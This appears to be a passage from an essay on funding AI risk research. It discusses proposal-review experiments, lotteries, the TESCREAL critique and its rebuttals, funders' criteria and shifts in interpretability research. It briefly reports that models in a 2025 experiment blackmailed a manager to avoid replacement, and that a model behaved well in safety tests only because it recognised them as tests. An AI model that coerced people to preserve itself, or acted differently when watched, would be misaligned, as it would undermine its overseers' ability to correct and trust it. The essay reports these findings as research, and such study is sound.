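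Since one AI model wrote all the proposals, no reviewer could be swayed by the reputation of an author or laboratory. Reviewers on an ordinary grant panel might agree more often because they recognise the same names, which would make their decisions look more reliable without necessarily making them better.

The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, and most of the others scored near chance. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It did much worse on the other 18, apparently because models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also scored near chance, though they were among the best models on general tests of working independently. With only 92 pairs, a score could be about ten points too high or too low by chance.

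Readers who discussed *TASTE* on the web forum LessWrong thought the comparison was unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. One author accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have conferred. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion so quickly. The short time is a good reason not to conclude that experts cannot judge proposals, although a busy reviewer may not spend much longer on each application.

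### Drawing lots

If reviewers can recognise bad proposals but cannot rank the good ones, a funder can use a partial lottery. Reviewers remove the proposals that are unsound or not feasible, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used this method to award small grants for unusual ideas. In another version, reviewers also pick out a few proposals they think are clearly the best, and the lottery decides only among those in the middle. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels cannot separate applications close to the cut-off.

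Shaw goes further in *The high priests of science are holding it hostage*. He argues that a small group of insiders decides which research gets money and shuts out brilliant ideas, and he wants a radically egalitarian way of funding scientists. Spreading money more widely suits inexpensive research much better than it suits a particle collider, because a thousand small grants to different people would not build one.

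A partial lottery reduces the influence of an applicant's pedigree but does not remove it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder can afford 20 grants and receives 100 equally good proposals, half from famous laboratories and half from unknown ones. Its reviewers favour the famous laboratories. If they rank all the proposals, famous laboratories get 16 of the 20 grants. If they only decide which proposals are good enough to enter a draw, they might admit 60, including 36 from famous laboratories. Famous laboratories would then win 12 of the 20 grants on average. Their advantage falls from 4:1 to 3:2, and what remains comes entirely from the reviewers' decisions about which proposals to admit.

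The number of proposals that reviewers eliminate before the draw therefore matters. The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. In its first round, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If AISI had chosen the 60 by lot, any bias towards familiar names could still have affected the much larger cut from 800 to 101. Removing applicants' names before that cut would have done more to reduce the bias.

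A lottery also wastes whatever the reviewers know. Suppose that the 20 proposals they rank highest each have a 30% chance of success, and that the 60 in the draw average 25%. With 20 grants to award, the funder would expect six successes from the ranking and five from the lottery. Losing one success may be acceptable if the lottery saves reviewers a lot of time or supports good people they would have overlooked. The loss would be too great if the reviewers were much better at ranking than this. A random draw does not guarantee variety either. If 50 of the 60 proposals depend on the same assumption, most of the winners probably will too, so a funder worried about this should set aside some grants for the other ten.

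The draw also lets the funder test whether reviewers' scores or applicants' reputations predict success, which bears directly on Shaw's evidence. Because chance alone decides which of the admitted proposals receive money, the winners include some that reviewers scored poorly and some from unknown applicants, and the funder can follow them all. To detect a real difference between a 30% and a 25% success rate with reasonable reliability, it would have to wait for results from about 1,250 projects of each kind.

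## What do critics infer from the intellectual roots of AI risk research?

Nobody has followed hundreds of AI risk projects to the end to see which kinds succeed, so people judging the field often turn to its history. The best-known critical history is *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile P. Torres published in *First Monday* in 2024. They trace the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, to eugenics, and conclude that researchers should instead build systems with well-defined uses. Other critics have since used the same history to criticize research on AI's dangers rather than the effort to build AGI.

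### The seven movements

TESCREAL stands for seven movements that Gebru and Torres treat as one bundle:

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically |
| Extropianism | The first organised form of transhumanism, from the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | AI will at some point begin to improve itself and soon far surpass people |
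| Cosmism (modern form) | People should go on to colonise space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better (a community that formed around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky) |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

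Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* is the transcript of a public conversation between the two. In it, Torres says the acronym began as a convenience, because whenever they mentioned Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* made the dangers of advanced AI widely known, they had to explain his ties to nearly every movement on the list.

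Gebru and Torres link the other six TESCREAL movements to eugenics through transhumanism. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, explains that they distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first, which Galton began, tried to control who had children. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. Twentieth-century eugenicists of the first wave developed transhumanism, and one of them, the biologist Julian Huxley, popularised the word in 1957.

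Gebru and Torres also claim that the movements in the bundle now share many members and expect AGI to bring either paradise or doom. They say some leading figures have expressed discriminatory views, cited the work of Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and intelligence, or put great weight on IQ. They also say sympathetic billionaires have given the movements tens of billions of dollars, which they think has motivated much of the work on AGI. In the reference entry *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the bundle's great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015.

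Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. Racist attitudes among people who direct research would be a serious matter even if the attitudes had no history, and having a eugenicist as an intellectual ancestor would matter little if none of his assumptions had survived. The evidence for intellectual descent is good for Bostrom, who joined the Extropians' email list as a student and whose *Superintelligence* discusses raising human intelligence by genetic selection, but it is much weaker for an effective altruist who buys malaria nets.

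### Two arguments from one history

Someone could use this history to argue that the feared danger is not real:

1. The belief that AGI might destroy humanity came from movements that descend from eugenics.
2. Beliefs that come from such movements are usually false.
3. Therefore, this belief is probably false.

To support premise 2, a critic would need evidence of the movements' record on factual questions. A critic who cites only their ancestry commits the genetic fallacy. A more careful critic might say that these movements expect paradise or doom, much as some religions do, and would believe in the danger whether or not it was real. If so, their conviction is no evidence that the danger is real. This should worry anyone who fears AI merely because Bostrom does, but it doesn't weaken any other grounds for that fear.

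Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* comes close to the fallacious version. It compares warnings about AI with older prophecies of the end of the world, and infers that the warnings matter more as an expression of ancient anxieties than for policy. Warnings about nuclear war also resemble those prophecies, yet governments were right to take the warnings seriously.

The history can also be part of an argument about what researchers should work on:

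1. Ideals inherited partly from eugenics drive the effort to build AGI.
2. This effort aims at systems that can perform any task and so have no defined use.
3. Nobody can design adequate tests for a system with no defined use, so nobody can show that it is safe.
4. The effort already harms people, especially marginalised groups, and diverts money and attention from more useful research.
5. Systems with well-defined uses can be useful, and engineers can test them properly.
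6. Researchers should prefer useful work that they can make safe to harmful work that they cannot.
7. Therefore, they should build systems with well-defined uses and stop pursuing AGI.

Gebru and Torres support this second argument much better than the argument that the danger is unreal. They ask which ideologies drive the race to build AGI and end with advice to people who build AI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, likewise concludes that the movement's attitudes produce systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. Globaia, in a simplified guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, also takes the paper's claim to be about what drives the race.

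Gebru and Torres evidently doubt that AGI will bring an apocalypse, but their recommendation doesn't depend on that doubt. If AGI might kill everyone, that would be a further reason not to build it. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a critical essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky, whom Torres counts among the bundle's leading figures, also wants to pause it indefinitely, though the two disagree about most of the reasons.

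The argument against pursuing AGI also works without premise 1, the historical one. If premises 2 to 6 are true, researchers should stop pursuing AGI regardless of its inventors' moral character, and if one of those premises is false, adding the history doesn't make the argument sound. The history may still help explain why people persist with a goal that has poor prospects. It also gives a funder some reason to discount promises of enormous benefits from people who expected a technological paradise before there was any evidence for one.

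Premise 3 probably needs the most defence. Engineers can't list everything that people will do with a general-purpose system, so they can't certify it for every use. But a hospital can test a general model for one chosen use, such as summarising patients' notes. Developers can also test for particular dangers, such as whether a model will help someone make a weapon. The premise is convincing if "safe" means safe in every use, but less so if it means safe enough for the uses that someone has approved and tested.

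### From building AGI to studying its dangers

A person who thinks nobody should build AGI can still support research on what would happen if a company did, just as an opponent of nuclear weapons can support research on fallout. A critic who wants to extend Gebru and Torres's conclusion to AI risk research therefore needs another premise, such as that the research helps companies build AGI or gives them an excuse to build it.

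According to Jaiswal, critics object that treating AGI as a safety problem lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while selling unsafe products and avoiding responsibility for the harm. This is a fair complaint about some safety work, including work that mainly makes a product easier to sell, but it fits poorly with research that measures a model's dangerous abilities and is used to argue against releasing it.

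Later critics have not always distinguished between the two targets. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI safety, cites Gebru and Torres for the claim that the AI safety movement itself has its intellectual roots in second-wave eugenics. It adds that the threat of apocalypse spurs members of the bundle to build AGI first rather than stopping them from developing it. That describes the companies that say they must lead AGI development to make it safe, but not Yudkowsky or a researcher who studies why image classifiers fail in fog.

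*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) distinguishes a concept, which is broad and widely shared, from a conception, which is one detailed interpretation of it. Most people agree that justice matters, for example, but disagree about what it requires. Similarly, TESCREAL's critics are attacking one conception of AI safety, which includes a particular view of AGI's place in human history. They could reject that conception and develop a better one without condemning the whole field as morally impure.

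### Crary on money and morals

The philosopher Alice Crary keeps her history of longtermism separate from her case against it. Her April talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary, 2026) challenges the usual account that effective altruists began with global poverty and only later turned to the far future. Yudkowsky wrote about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill gave their movement that name, and Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. Crary infers that longtermism came first. These facts show that the two groups knew each other but are weak evidence that one gave rise to the other. Her evidence about Bostrom is stronger. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and four years later defined "existential risk" partly as a threat to a transhumanist future.

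Crary then turns to funding. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped found two institutes that study such risks. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, received $14 million from Elon Musk and, in 2021, $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Crary concludes only that money does not reliably indicate good ideas. That doesn't make it a reliable sign of bad ones, but her point weakens the common argument that a prominent idea is probably right, since the idea may be prominent largely because rich people paid to spread it.

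She then argues that longtermism fails as a moral theory. She says it adds up well-being across all times and places, so that a vast population whose lives are barely tolerable could be better than a smaller, happier one. She also thinks such abstract calculation hides injustices that people can understand only through their history. Many philosophers share her first worry, and neither objection depends on who funded Bostrom.

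If Crary is right about longtermism, AI risk research loses one justification, but how much that matters depends on how likely the danger is. If AI had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of killing all eight billion people now alive, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, without counting anyone in the future. If the chance were one in a billion, it would be eight lives, and only the enormous number of possible future people could make the risk a priority. Brennan says that people who worry about AI generally expect powerful systems well before 2100 and are not relying on a minute probability. Their dispute with Torres is therefore mainly about facts.

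Crary does address the facts briefly. She doubts that language models will improve themselves explosively, because she thinks this would require agency, by which she means the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to follow it. But Chen and colleagues reported that AI agents have already found training methods that beat those of experienced researchers. So AI can help improve AI whether or not it has agency in Crary's sense, although this does not prove that the improvement will be explosive.

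### Grba on who makes the forecasts

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, gives a harsher account of existential risk studies, the academic field concerned with threats to humanity's survival or future. He describes its members as mostly white men from wealthy Western countries who work at well-funded institutions. He reports that in 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropians' list an email that used a racial slur and claimed that white people were more intelligent than Black people, and that Bostrom's 2023 apology did not withdraw the claim. Although the email is good evidence about the attitudes of an influential founder, it has no bearing on whether people can control a very capable AI system.

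The field's uniformity is more relevant, because people with similar lives may overlook the same possibilities. Here too, a critic has to say what the researchers overlooked. Grba says that the field pays little attention to the economic and political causes of dangerous technology, and dismisses proposals to stop developing it as infeasible. The first complaint is plausible, but the second no longer applies to everyone in the field. As Crary herself mentions, Yudkowsky wants governments to halt AI research even at the risk of war.

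Grba also argues, regardless of anyone's background, that forecasters can't check their predictions about AGI against earlier cases, because nobody has a precise definition of intelligence and AGI's arrival would be a unique event. He thinks most such speculation therefore has no legitimate role in policy. The lack of earlier cases is a reason to distrust exact probabilities. But forecasters who call the danger negligible have no earlier cases to consult either, and a government that waits for a precedent has in effect accepted their low estimate. Grba himself finds one worry plausible, that engineers may irreversibly hand critical tasks to powerful systems they can't adequately control.

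### Replies about logic and history

The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres and Gebru of the genetic fallacy. It imagines someone attacking democracy by inventing an ideology called "Demotism", which covers democracy, fascism and communism, and then listing the crimes of Demotists. One can discredit anything by grouping it with something terrible. The post also objects that Torres traces descent from movement to movement without limit, a standard by which a person with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would count as a eugenicist.

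This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the history that AI is not dangerous, or that donating malaria nets is wrong. It doesn't answer the complaint that nobody can test a system with no defined use, because that complaint isn't about history. The post also argues from origins when the origins support its view. In reply to a journalist who wrote that fears about AI come from science fiction, it says that they come from many smart people thinking about where AI is heading. It then gives an actual argument, that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to wipe out humanity, and critics need to answer that argument.

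The post traces effective altruism to Ord, MacAskill and Peter Singer, and says that none of them is a eugenicist. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, whom Bungacast interviewed about the acronym in *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), make a different objection in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They share some of the critics' complaints, especially about Silicon Valley's elites, but argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. If they are right, being a transhumanist doesn't determine someone's politics. But this doesn't refute Gebru and Torres's claim about influence, because the people who fund AGI may not belong to the progressive wings.

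Brennan accepts more of the history and finds TESCREAL a useful name for the assumptions behind a debate, but thinks Torres is wrong to treat it as a creed that everyone in the debate accepts in full. Yudkowsky thinks that AGI built with present knowledge would wipe out humanity, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI causes deaths. Yet both share several assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about almost everything except liberal democracy.

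*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of AI executives' public statements, supports this reading. It scored their texts on how strongly they express faith in technology as the driver of progress. The scores varied widely. A 2024 text by Sam Altman of OpenAI was strongly in favour of the doctrine, and a 2023 text by Dario Amodei of Anthropic was strongly against it. In many texts, executives took concerns about AI seriously, but they very rarely contradicted the doctrine's core. Public statements may not reveal what executives believe, but this pattern is what one would expect if they disagreed about the risks while sharing assumptions about technology.

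Brennan's reading of the bundle is more useful to a funder than Torres's. Torres treats it as a creed, and it is hard to know what to do about a creed that many of its supposed followers have never heard of. Brennan treats it as assumptions that both sides of a debate share. A funder can identify and test such an assumption, and if it is false, projects that look like rivals may fail together.

### Did these researchers come from elsewhere?

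Another reply is that many AI safety researchers have nothing to do with the seven movements. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) provide the most systematic evidence in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of 2,783 candidate papers. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system unreliable. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, including the papers that directly discuss existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues an older tradition of making technology safe, as in aviation.

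The survey shows that AI safety research includes more than speculation about superintelligence, but it only partly tests the reply. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by the risk they addressed and the method they used, which doesn't show what the researchers believed or how they came to the subject. A longtermist can write a paper about noisy data. The search terms also influenced the result, because a paper had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is the standard term for a system that copes well with noise. As Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, the survey also leaves out online forums such as LessWrong and many papers that weren't peer reviewed. That is where one would expect to find most of the people Gebru and Torres have in mind.

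Papers on noisy data also don't show that the fear of losing control of AI came from outside transhumanism. The history of that fear is better evidence. According to Grba, the mathematician John von Neumann considered and rejected the possibility of runaway AI in the 1940s, and Jack Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a code-breaker, described an "intelligence explosion" two decades later. Organised transhumanism did not begin until the late 1980s. More recently, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has argued that systems that pursue fixed goals too efficiently may become impossible to control.

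So at least some people reached this worry through computing. This doesn't prove them right, and the movements may still have made the idea famous and paid for most of the work on it. To settle the matter, a critic could sample researchers who study loss of control and record their training, funding and what first interested them in the subject.

### Criticising AGI by its present effects

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same recommendation as Gebru and Torres but rely very little on history. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. For example, people use the same term for very different things and wrongly think that they agree. Vague goals also lead to bad experiments, because almost any result can count as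 progress towards AGI. And researchers may rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for, which can cause bigger problems later. The group recommends specific goals, several approaches at once, and a wider range of people to choose among them.

One of the traps, the "goal lottery", does concern origins. Incentives, circumstances or luck lead people to adopt a goal that lacks scientific, engineering or social merit. OpenAI, for instance, defines AGI by how well it does economically valuable work, which suits a company better than it suits science. But a goal adopted for such reasons is a trap only if it also lacks merit. Neural networks became popular again in the 2010s partly because suitable chips happened to be available, and they turned out to work very well. Before that, researchers had neglected them for decades for reasons that proved mistaken. Luck can promote or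 suppress a good idea, so one still has to examine the idea after finding that luck was involved.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also argues from present effects. It says talk of AGI makes its arrival seem inevitable and so gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems people already use. Critics and defenders can both check such claims by looking at what researchers test and what governments do, so this kind of criticism is easier to answer and harder to dismiss than an argument about Galton.

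These objections apply to AI risk research only where it has the same faults. A project on "making AGI safe" without defining AGI may well fall into several of the traps, while one that measures how often a named model lies to its user under stated conditions avoids most of them.

### Applying the same scrutiny to everyone

AI companies pay for a large share of AI risk research, so people who care about origins should examine that money as closely as they examine Tallinn's. A company has a motive to play down dangers to sell its products, but it may also have a motive to exaggerate them, since a frightening product sounds powerful. Grba adds that leading companies sometimes call for licences that only they could easily obtain. Knowing that a company paid for a study therefore doesn't tell us whether the study is more likely to understate or exaggerate the dangers.

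A company's choice of which questions to fund may be a bigger problem than dishonest answers. A company has good reason to pay for research that makes an AI model obey instructions, and less reason to pay for research on whether anyone should build the next one. Even if every researcher it hires is honest, as in Holman and Bruner's model of drug research, researchers would still learn much more about the questions that suit the company.

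The critics have commitments too. In Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, Torres describes being a "true believer" who gave talks at longtermist organisations and published dozens of articles defending the movement, before turning against it around the end of 2019. A former member knows things that outsiders don't, but may also want to justify having left. Gebru says in the conversation with Torres that she approached them about a paper because she was interested in how eugenic thought influences the AGI movement. Someone who starts by looking for eugenics is likely to find some, so an equally thorough history of a rival goal in AI would be a useful comparison. Gebru also says that the movement's control of funding was keeping her from doing her own work, which gives her a stake in the outcome.

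Defenders sometimes treat the origins of the critics' views as a refutation. Brennan notes that Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and argues that many disabled people and premature babies would die without innovation. That is a strong objection to Torres's proposal. But Brennan also presents a rejection of technological progress as the source of Torres's whole critique, which is an argument from origin like the ones Brennan criticises. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and traces the critics' views to theological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. If those origins discredited the critics, transhumanism's roots in eugenics would discredit it too.

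Supposedly neutral work also has funders. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's main support came from Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, and several of Blili-Hamelin's co-authors work at Google or at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone can see from the published search terms that a search for "robust" will find papers on robustness. Noticing this is more useful than inventing a motive, which a suspicious reader could do for either paper.

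### What experiments add

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, nobody could test his claims on a system remotely like the ones he described, so readers had little to judge them by except his arguments and reputation. Researchers can now observe some of the behaviour that people used to argue about. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put language models from several companies in charge of email at fictional businesses, and some of the models blackmailed a manager to stop him from replacing them.

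Such results make the source less important, provided that others can check them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some dangerous behaviour has a 20% chance of being real. A company that benefits from alarming news would report the behaviour 80% of the time if it were real and 40% of the time if it were not. A laboratory with no such motive would also report it 80% of the time if it were real, but only 10% of the time if it were not. A report from the company should raise the chance to 33%, and a report from the laboratory should raise it to 67%. Now suppose that outsiders repeat the experiment and get a result that is 20 times as likely if the behaviour is real as if it is not. The chances rise to 91% and 98%, so the difference due to the source shrinks from 33 percentage points to about 7.

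Anthropic published the code for its blackmail experiment, so a critic who distrusts the company can run it. The critic may still object that the situation was contrived, because the researchers gave the models few other ways to avoid replacement. This is a sensible objection to the experiment's design, and it limits what we can conclude about how models behave in ordinary offices. It would be just as sensible if a university had run the test.

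Experiments provide less evidence about systems that do not exist yet. Predicting a loss of human control from blackmail in an imaginary office requires assuming that more capable models will keep such tendencies, that developers will fail to remove them, and that people will give the models enough power to do great harm. Researchers who learned the subject in the same community, and the reviewers who read their work, may all find these assumptions natural. The history that Gebru and Torres tell could still help a critic decide which of these assumptions to question first.

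## How should origins count when funding AI risk research?

A funder who finds a doubtful assumption, unlike a critic, still has to decide whether to pay for the projects that depend on it. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI risk research. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about as much as it directed to all its causes together in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

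### What funders ask for

Open Philanthropy's criteria for technical research are clearest in its *Request for Proposals* (2025), an open call with a budget of about $40 million and typical grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The call listed 21 research areas and marked the ones Open Philanthropy was most eager to support. It set a high bar for three others: new kinds of model that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new approaches to controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy admitted the list was biased towards areas its evaluators already knew, and did not claim these were objectively the most important.

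Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* warns philanthropists that choosing causes by familiarity can make them overlook better opportunities. Choosing projects this way is easier to defend, since evaluators probably judge familiar work more accurately. But an idea from an unfamiliar tradition then has to be better than a familiar one to have the same chance of being funded.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving began making larger grants more quickly. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to Jacob Tsimerman, the organisation approved an initial $10 million for his institute, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medal is good evidence that he can recognise and attract good mathematicians, but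 weak evidence that mathematicians will make AI safer. The grantmakers also recommended over $70 million for Redwood Research, praising its track record, and $68 million for Epoch AI, more than double their support over the previous four years. Grantmakers who spend less time on each proposal will probably rely more on applicants' past achievements.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and charities. The first round awarded over £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: a proposal should be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and the team should be likely to deliver it.

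Pedigree counts under the last criterion. Applicants had to link to a career profile and list up to five earlier pieces of relevant research. The guidance also welcomed people who had never considered the subject before, but they may have nothing relevant to list. AISI gave shortlisted applicants four weeks with an expert who helped them improve their proposals. This could make up for some of the disadvantage, but not for applicants who were not shortlisted.

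OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about a fifth of the first round's total. The guidance lets each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a company could favour research that suits its business, which is not among the published criteria. This is only a possibility, but AISI could make it easier to check by publishing each funder's scores separately.

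Personal connections matter more openly at Manifund, a nonprofit that lets selected people, called regrantors, decide where some of its money goes. It wants regrantors with taste, capacity and "dealflow", a supply of promising projects that depends partly on whom they know. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes how four people gave $143,000 in 2023 to start Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new research organisation. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant.

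Manifund argues that a few successes like this can prove the value of its programme, because most of the benefit of giving comes from rare hits. This is right if the hits are worth more than everything the programme has spent. But a large grant shows only that another funder was impressed, not that the research has produced results. An early grant also helps a group build the record that later funders look for, so two equally able groups can end up with very different records if only one gets early money.

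### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Before choosing projects, many funders choose problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, one such funder explains importance as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, tractability as how much progress more work would bring, and neglectedness as how little others are already doing about it.

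One way to make the criteria exact is to define them so that they multiply:

Benefit per extra dollar = benefit of solving 1% of the problem × percentage solved by a 1% increase in spending × percentage increase in spending from an extra dollar.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving a problem would be worth $1,000 million, and that a 10% increase in spending would solve 2% of it. If the world spends $50 million on the problem, another $5 million is a 10% increase and would produce $20 million in benefits. If the world spends $500 million, the same $5 million is a 1% increase. It would solve about 0.2% of the problem and produce $2 million in benefits, less than it cost.

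These criteria measure whether a problem is worth pursuing, because a problem can score well on all of them even if nobody knows whether the danger is real. For example, Open Philanthropy said it saw plausible but not conclusive reasons to expect AI systems to develop goals that conflict with people's, and it offered to fund research that could show how likely this is.

Neglectedness is the least reliable of the three. In the formula, it matters only because the first few million dollars usually achieve more than later ones. *tlevin's quick takes* argues that people overuse it and should look directly at what more money would achieve now, though it may help someone scanning thousands of possible causes. A problem may also be neglected because earlier attempts failed, so its history is useful. If researchers tried an approach seriously and gave up, its neglect is a reason for caution, but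 if the field's founders were never interested in it, there may be easy progress left to make.

The formula does not need a separate term for origin, because a doubtful inherited assumption already lowers a problem's tractability, and a question that serves only a few people already has less importance. But the formula scores one problem at a time, so it does not account for the risk that several projects that share an origin will fail together. A funder has to check for that separately.

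### How interpretability researchers changed direction

Funders and researchers often change what they pursue without settling what is true. A recent example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A neural network consists largely of simple units called neurons, and early researchers tried to work out what each one did. But some neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

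If superposition is common, studying neurons one by one will reveal little about how a network works. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent the original network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to a single concept.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, tested whether these features helped with the practical task of recognising requests with harmful intent, including requests that used tricks absent from the training examples. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which pattern of internal activity goes with harmful requests.

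The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A classifier using only one feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders less priority. Smith and colleagues had still found the tool helpful for spotting faults in their data, and said they might return to it if someone made progress on its main problems. They warned that it was extremely hard to tell its fundamental flaws from fixable ones. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published that December, explains that the tool "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment". *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that it can be reasonable to keep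 working on a more ambitious version of the tool, but that this is different from believing that current versions are great.

Other evidence is more directly relevant to how well sparse autoencoders work. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match them on several tasks where they had looked promising. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes an artificial test where researchers knew the true features in advance. Three of the four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they reproduced most of the network's activity. This is a serious problem for those designs, but a better design might not have it.

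The DeepMind team regretted taking so long to learn this. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduced a network's activity, without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. Google DeepMind now recommends checking progress against "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for a goal for future ones. For example, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave in certain safety tests, but only because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers partly suppressed this recognition, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The most effective way to suppress the recognition came from comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on that method.

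In late 2026 some researchers went back to studying neurons, starting by questioning the assumption that had led the field away from them. In 2019 Nick Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which an image model seemed to store its concept of a car among neurons for dogs. Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this interpretation was mistaken, because no later part of the network recovers the car from those neurons and Cammarata has never seen another such circuit. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one recent language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately.

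In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic retested three common objections to studying neurons. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

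This does not show that neurons are the right thing to study. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found that most neurons in one model have a single dominant role, but they accept that some really combine unrelated roles. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports tests on 23 models, in which larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest model in one family needed about twenty times as many for each piece of text as the smallest. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had also done worse than such a classifier on a similar task, although neurons at least need no extra training.

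Cammarata's account is a good example of a history that a funder can use. If a field gave up on neurons partly because it misread one circuit, that is a reason to test them again. The misreading alone doesn't show that superposition is rare, so the new measurements matter.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted from aiming mainly at a full account of how models work towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It changed partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people need other ways to monitor them, and partly because people increasingly need to investigate misbehaviour by current models. These reasons make other work more urgent, but they don't imply that a full account is impossible.

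### A grant that depends on an inherited assumption

Suppose a funder is considering a project that would cost $5 million. A useful result would be worth $100 million. The project has a 20% chance of producing one if an assumption the researchers inherited from their field is true, and no chance if it is false. These numbers are invented, and treating every other outcome as worth nothing keeps the earlier formula for expected value simple.

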